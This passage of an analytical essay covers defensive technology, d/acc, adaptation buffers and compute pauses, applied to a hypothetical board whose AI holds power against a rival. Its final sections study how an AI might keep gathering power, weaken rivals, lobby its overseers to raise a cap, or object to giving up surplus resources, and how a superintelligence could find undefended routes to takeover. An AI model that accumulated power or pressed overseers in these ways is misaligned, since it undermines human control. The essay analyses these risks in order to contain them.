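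Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for governments, companies and research funders. They took their model from climate policy, where low-emission technologies reduce the harm from fossil fuels. They suggest delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk while advancing three kinds that reduce it:

- Safety technologies change the risky technology itself. A recent example is an "off switch" for dangerous virology knowledge in AI models, which Anthropic and AE Studio built, according to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026).
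- Defensive technologies, such as respirators, reduce the harm without changing the risky technology.
- Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk.

All of this requires somebody to predict what a technology will do and to speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are sometimes possible. This modest claim remains in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), which puts more emphasis on how technologies affect one another.

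Vitalik Buterin popularized a similar idea, defensive acceleration (d/acc), in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) says that the "d" also stands for decentralized and democratic, so a technology has to favor defense without giving more power to a central authority.

Buterin thinks the two conditions belong together because free societies do best when defense is easy. When defense is hard, he expects either catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who never steps down. The board's AI could become such a protector. Buterin also warns that central authorities can create danger themselves. His example is risky virus research funded by several governments, which he says may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic. The pandemic's origin is still disputed, but his general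 point doesn't depend on it.

Buterin has continued to develop the idea. In July 2025 he published *My response to AI 2027*, the essay Kokotajlo reposted about defending against a hostile superintelligence. In 2026 he debated Guillaume Verdon, founder of Extropic, on whether anyone can or should steer AI progress (recorded in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration*). He now also talks about "sanctuary technology", which *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (2026) describes as systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

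AI could help build these defenses. otto.barten and Martin describe an "AI wrapper" that uses progress in AI to make the world safer, and cite Carlsmith's "AI for AI safety" as an earlier discussion of the idea. They hope it could reduce the need for global agreements that are hard to reach, such as one to pause AI development.

### How better defenses reduce the power an AI needs

Most directly, defensive technology makes each unit of defense more effective. In the earlier example of a rival with 10 units and a 5% limit on the yearly risk, raising *k* from 1 to 10 cuts the requirement from 190 units to 19, and raising *k* to 100 cuts the requirement to 1.9. The first improvement lowers the requirement by 171 units and the second by only about 17, so a board worried about its AI's size should start where attack is easiest.

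Defensive technology can also protect people without a guardian who controls it. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that people can end without a list of who is infected or the authority to lock anyone in. They carry pocket devices that detect the new virus in the air and share readings in a form that protects each owner's privacy. About 60% of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay home if they test positive. This is enough to end the outbreak because air filters have already reduced transmission. If those precautions cut transmission by 60%, the filters alone only have to reduce it to fewer than 2.5 new infections per case on average.

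Third, defensive technology can weaken a rival's motive to attack. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the threshold for deterring a profit-seeking attacker is proportional to what a break-in is worth. If encryption made the stolen data worth a quarter as much, the threshold in their example would fall from 4 to 1, and the defender who had been attacked before would now deter attacks without doing anything more.

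These savings multiply. The table adds one improvement at a time, with invented numbers.

| Improvement added | Total defense needed | Part the AI must supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 190 |
| Each unit of defense counts ten times as much | 19 | 19 |
| The rival attacks in one year out of five, not every year | 3 | 3 |
| Other people supply 2 of the units | 3 | 1 |

In the third row, an attack can succeed 25% of the time without pushing the yearly risk above 5%, because it happens only one year in five. This saving is fragile because if the board has misjudged the rival and it attacks every year, the yearly risk is 25%. The board can't test a rival's intentions the way it can test whether a patch works on its own machines. It should therefore rely mostly on the other two savings and keep some spare capacity in case the third disappears.

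### Using the time before a capability spreads

Better defenses take time to build, and attackers' tools improve in the meantime. Helen Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that training the most advanced AI keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. She says something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later, which is roughly how much time defenders might have.

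This makes it hard to keep a dangerous ability away from criminals forever. Toner compares the problem to a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Even nuclear nonproliferation, where there was a scarce material to control, has required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

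Toner proposes treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyber conflict, she suggests training power and water companies, building the best AI into widely used security software, and planning for recovery from major attacks. For biology, her suggestions include screening, stockpiles, disease monitoring and treatments that work against many pathogens. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as necessary alongside limits on what AI systems can do.

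In 2026, AI companies gave defenders early or restricted access to models that are good at hacking, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and the models in OpenAI's Daybreak program. But the head start may be short. In July 2026, AISI estimated that freely available models catch up with the leading ones on cyber tasks in four to seven months. AISI had earlier estimated that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the leading models would handle tasks only about two to three times as long as the freely available ones can.

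A few months can still make a large difference if defenders use them well. Suppose early access reveals 1,000 serious flaws and developers repair 150 a month. If free models catch up after four months, 400 flaws remain for attackers to find, but none remain if they take seven. A company that gives defenders early access should therefore tell them how soon it expects attackers to have similar tools.

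Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of a capability, for example by keeping the newest models private for a while. The other is to forecast the capability before it arrives. Suppose a hospital network needs twelve months to replace its old machines. If it starts when a new model appears and free models follow four to seven months later, it is exposed for five to eight months. If a reliable forecast lets it start six months earlier, it is exposed for two months at most. Forecasting also has the advantage of not requiring anyone to control who uses the model.

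Results from funded programs are uneven. The AI Cyber Challenge showed that automated repair can be cheap but is far from complete. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab is well funded, but research funding isn't evidence that anyone is safer. The need in biology may soon be more urgent. According to *Five Things*, SecureBio told policymakers in July 2026 to prepare for a "Bio Mythos" moment, presumably a model that does for biology what Mythos Preview did for hacking. A buffer of a few months would be long enough for some countries to tighten DNA screening, but far too short for them to clean the air in their buildings.

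### Paying for defenses that everyone shares

Shared defenses need funding that private companies have little reason to provide. Buterin notes that the leading projects in vaccines and most of the other fields he cares about are proprietary, which makes it harder to win the public's trust. He wants better ways to fund open projects without letting a central planner choose them.

He helped to develop quadratic funding, in which a matching fund gives more to projects with many small supporters than to those with a few large ones. In its basic form, a hundred people who each give $1 can direct $10,000 to a project, while one person who gives $100 directs only $100. Critics found that it favored projects people see every day, while obscure software that thousands of other programs rely on got nothing. This is a serious flaw for security, because a weakness in such software would be valuable to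 a rival.

Buterin's newer method, deep funding, asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two pieces of software contributed more to a third, and by how much. He thinks people are poor at judging large totals. In one study he cites, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Each juror answers only a few questions, and anyone can submit an AI model that fills in the rest. The method then combines the models so that the result best fits the jurors' answers.

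The board could use a similar method to decide which shared software to support. The open competition would also limit the influence of the board's own AI over where the money goes, since the AI's estimates would count only to the extent that they agreed with human judgments. But a rival could enter a model that was accurate on most questions but undervalued the software the rival planned to attack, so the board would need some jurors to check the most security-critical software themselves.

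### Difficulties and replies

Many defensive tools also help attackers. Suppose a new tool makes the board's AI ten times as effective at finding flaws, but rivals obtain it and become five times as effective at exploiting them. Starting from *k* = 1, the balance improves only to 2, and the requirement falls from 190 units to 95, rather than to the 19 it would reach if the rivals gained nothing. If the tool makes the rivals twenty times as effective, the requirement rises to 380. Bostrom called a technology neutral for security if it helps both sides equally, unless a responsible country develops it first and gains a lead. Every country is likely to consider itself responsible, so this exception could justify a great deal of weapons research.

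A better reply is to choose technologies that are of little use for attack. Buterin wants tools that work better for building and protecting than for destroying, and that keep people safe whether or not "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Air filters and memory-safe software meet this standard fairly well. An AI that searches for flaws doesn't, so its developers may need to give it to defenders first, and that head start may last only a few months.

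A purely defensive technology can make war more likely if it protects one side from retaliation. Suppose two countries deter each other with 100 missiles each, and one builds a shield around its cities that stops 90% of incoming missiles. Ten missiles would still get through, which is enough to deter an attack. But if the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 90 of the other's missiles, only ten remain, and the shield stops all but one of those. The shield makes striking first more tempting because it protects the cities much better against a weakened reply than against a full attack.

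A shield's effect depends heavily on what it protects. If it covers missile silos and leaves cities open, both sides' ability to retaliate becomes more secure, and each has less to gain by striking first. The board's backups and successors resemble shields around silos because they let the board survive an attack without helping it attack anyone else. A national network that could quickly cut itself off from the internet is more ambiguous, because it would also let the government launch a destructive computer virus without being infected itself. The board could reduce this danger by publishing the design and helping other countries build the same protection.

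An excellent defense does nothing until people adopt it. If an AI hacks equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, Buterin wants the equipment's owners to be legally liable for the damage. A company that believed it had a 1% chance each year of owing $20 million would have reason to spend up to $200,000 a year on security that removed the risk. Under a liability rule, the government doesn't have to specify which technology to use, so the rule is less likely to become outdated.

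But liability gives only a weak incentive to a company that would go bankrupt long before it paid for a catastrophe. Buterin accepts that some people who use AI couldn't pay for the harm they cause, and that liability wouldn't restrain armies. Requiring insurance would help with the first problem. For hospitals and water companies that can't afford better equipment, the government would do better to pay for it than to sue them afterwards.

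Getting defensive technology adopted may also require the authority it was supposed to replace. Somebody has to enforce building codes and DNA screening, and Buterin himself blames compulsory vaccination and social distancing for a political backlash that may last decades. Still, the authority to require air filters is much less dangerous than the authority to search every laboratory. A health inspector can enforce an air filter rule without the board's AI, and can continue to do so after an election replaces the government.

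An AI that actively stops attackers needs more authority. If the owner of a dangerous AI doesn't want it stopped, otto.barten and Martin think perhaps only a police AI could intervene, within the legal limits described earlier. A government could relax those limits, but that would create new risks for its citizens. otto.barten and Martin also note that defenses can make a takeover harder without anyone having to stop the attacker. This is a strong reason for the board to prefer hardened systems to an AI that seeks out attackers.

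### Buying time with a pause

The criticism Buterin takes most seriously is that building these defenses might take decades, while some people in AI safety expect superintelligence within about six years. If they are right, speeding up defense isn't enough, and somebody also has to slow the dangerous technology. If liability proved insufficient, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, because he thinks a year of emergency effort can achieve more than a century of complacent work.

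In one version, industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three major international bodies to keep working, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. Consumer laptops wouldn't need the signatures. Each signature would work for all chips or none, so the bodies couldn't exempt one country's army. Buterin prefers this to one country racing ahead and then forcing limits on the others.

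If such a pause cuts the power of the board's AI and its rival by the same 99%, the chance of a successful attack stays the same under the ratio formula, because only the ratio between them matters. The benefit comes from using the time to raise *k*, for example by repairing software or building respirators, before the chips start again. If the rival has hidden even a few chips, though, the pause makes the board less safe while it lasts. With *k* at 10 and 19 units of defense against 10 of attack, a pause that removed 99% of the board's power but only 90% of the rival's would raise the chance of a successful attack from 5% to 34%.

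The three bodies would also hold a lot of power, since any one of them could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. This power is safer than most because they couldn't easily use it to build anything or conquer anyone. But a rival might bribe or threaten one of them into refusing just before an attack, when the board most needed its AI. The board would therefore need defenses that keep running without the AI, as it already does in case of a mistaken shutdown.

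Bostrom was willing to accept the use of force if defense fell behind. He imagined that someone had invented machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, and that it was much easier to make a self-replicating weapon with them than a defense against one. If a country refused controls and persuasion failed, he thought other nations would have to use force until the defense was ready, but only as much as they needed to reduce the threat to an acceptable level. The order of development matters a lot, because a world that builds the weapon first may have only violent options left.

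### An attacker who finds another way

The hardest problem is an attacker so intelligent that it finds a route nobody thought to defend. Seth Herd, who had already replied to Buterin in *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, commented on otto.barten and Martin's article that defenses of the kind Buterin proposes could work against AGI, but not really against a superintelligence that can innovate and plan far better than people. He considers the defenses a stopgap that provides months or years of additional safety, though he thinks that time might be crucial.

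Toner limits her own proposal in a similar way. She defends it as a response to people who misuse AI, because societies have long experience adapting to criminals' use of new tools. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against machines more capable than humans, which societies have never faced. She also doubts that it would work if several new dangers, economic disruption and a political crisis all arrived within a few years.

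A small chance of an undefended route can greatly increase the power that the board needs elsewhere. Suppose the rival has a 3% chance each year of finding a route on which the board's defenses have no effect. To keep the total risk at 5%, the board must then hold the risk from known routes to about 2.1%. With *k* at 10, this takes about 48 units of power, up from 19. If the 3% chance rises to 6%, no amount of power on the known routes is enough.

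General barriers can reduce this chance somewhat, because they block even attacks that nobody has described. For example, a computer with no outside connection is safe from many hacking methods that haven't been invented yet. But nobody can measure how much of the danger from a superintelligence remains after such precautions. Herd's objection is therefore strong against the claim that defensive technology is a complete answer to AI takeover. It is much weaker in the board's current situation, where the rivals' AIs are about as capable as its own. The objection also gives the board a reason to support limits on how far ahead any one AI can get.

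### Would the AI stop at the lower requirement?

Defensive technology that reduces the power an AI needs will reduce the power it gathers only if the AI stops when it has enough. An AI with a fixed risk limit will stop once it meets the limit, but an AI told to make the risk as small as possible will keep gathering power however good the technology is.

Between these two is an AI that weighs the risk against the drawbacks of holding power. Suppose it regards each unit it holds as being as bad as an extra 0.025 percentage points of risk. It then chooses *D* to make

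*A* / (*A* + *kD*) + 0.00025 × *D*

as small as possible. The best choice is √(*A* / (0.00025*k*)) − *A*/*k*, which gives these amounts for a rival with 10 units.

| *k* | AI that stops at a 5% risk | AI that weighs risk against power | AI that only minimizes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 190 | all it can get |
| 10 | 19 | 62 | all it can get |
| 100 | 1.9 | 20 | all it can get |

Better technology shrinks the AI in the middle column much less than it shrinks the one with a fixed limit. When *k* rises tenfold, each unit of defense achieves more, and the AI uses part of that improvement for extra safety. At *k* = 10 it holds 62 units and reduces the risk to 1.6%. This may be a sensible use of a better defense, but a board that expected its AI to shrink by nine tenths would find that it shrank by only two thirds.

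The board could cancel this reduction by tightening its risk limit. If it responded to a tenfold improvement by lowering the limit from 5% to 0.5%, the AI would need 199 units, slightly more than before the improvement. This is plausible, because governments often demand more safety when it becomes easier to achieve. The board should decide how much risk it can accept before the new technology arrives, and treat any later change as a decision to let its AI hold more power.

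The board also has to decide what probability of a good enough outcome is high enough for the AI to stop gathering power. Bostrom's rule of thumb was to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He called this a kind of satisficing rule, since it accepts any outcome that is good enough, but following it still means making the probability as high as possible. An AI that applied the same rule to the board's survival would accept a merely adequate future for the board but keep gathering power to make that future slightly more certain.

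If the board can't be sure that its AI accepts such a level, it can cap what the AI may hold. Defensive technology makes a cap much safer. With a cap of 25 units, the yearly risk is 29% when *k* is 1, which no board would accept, but 3.8% when *k* is 10. A risk-minimizing AI that can't gather more units can still reduce the risk by improving the technology, so the cap may also turn its efforts toward better patches and cleaner air.

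The AI could also reduce the risk by weakening rivals or persuading the board to raise the cap. The cap therefore has to cover influence over people as well as chips and money, and influence is the hardest of these to measure. If the board's AI is corrigible in the way it is supposed to be, it would respect the cap even if it disagreed. If its corrigibility is in doubt, someone outside its control has to own the power stations and be able to check how many chips it uses.

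Developing the defenses first, so that the AI never holds 190 units, would be much easier than reducing its power later. An AI that gathered 190 units before the technology improved would have to give up 171 of them to get down to the 19 it needs. It could reasonably object that the balance might worsen again and that replacing the units would take years. The board could answer this objection by moving the surplus to a separate agency, which would return it only after a public vote.
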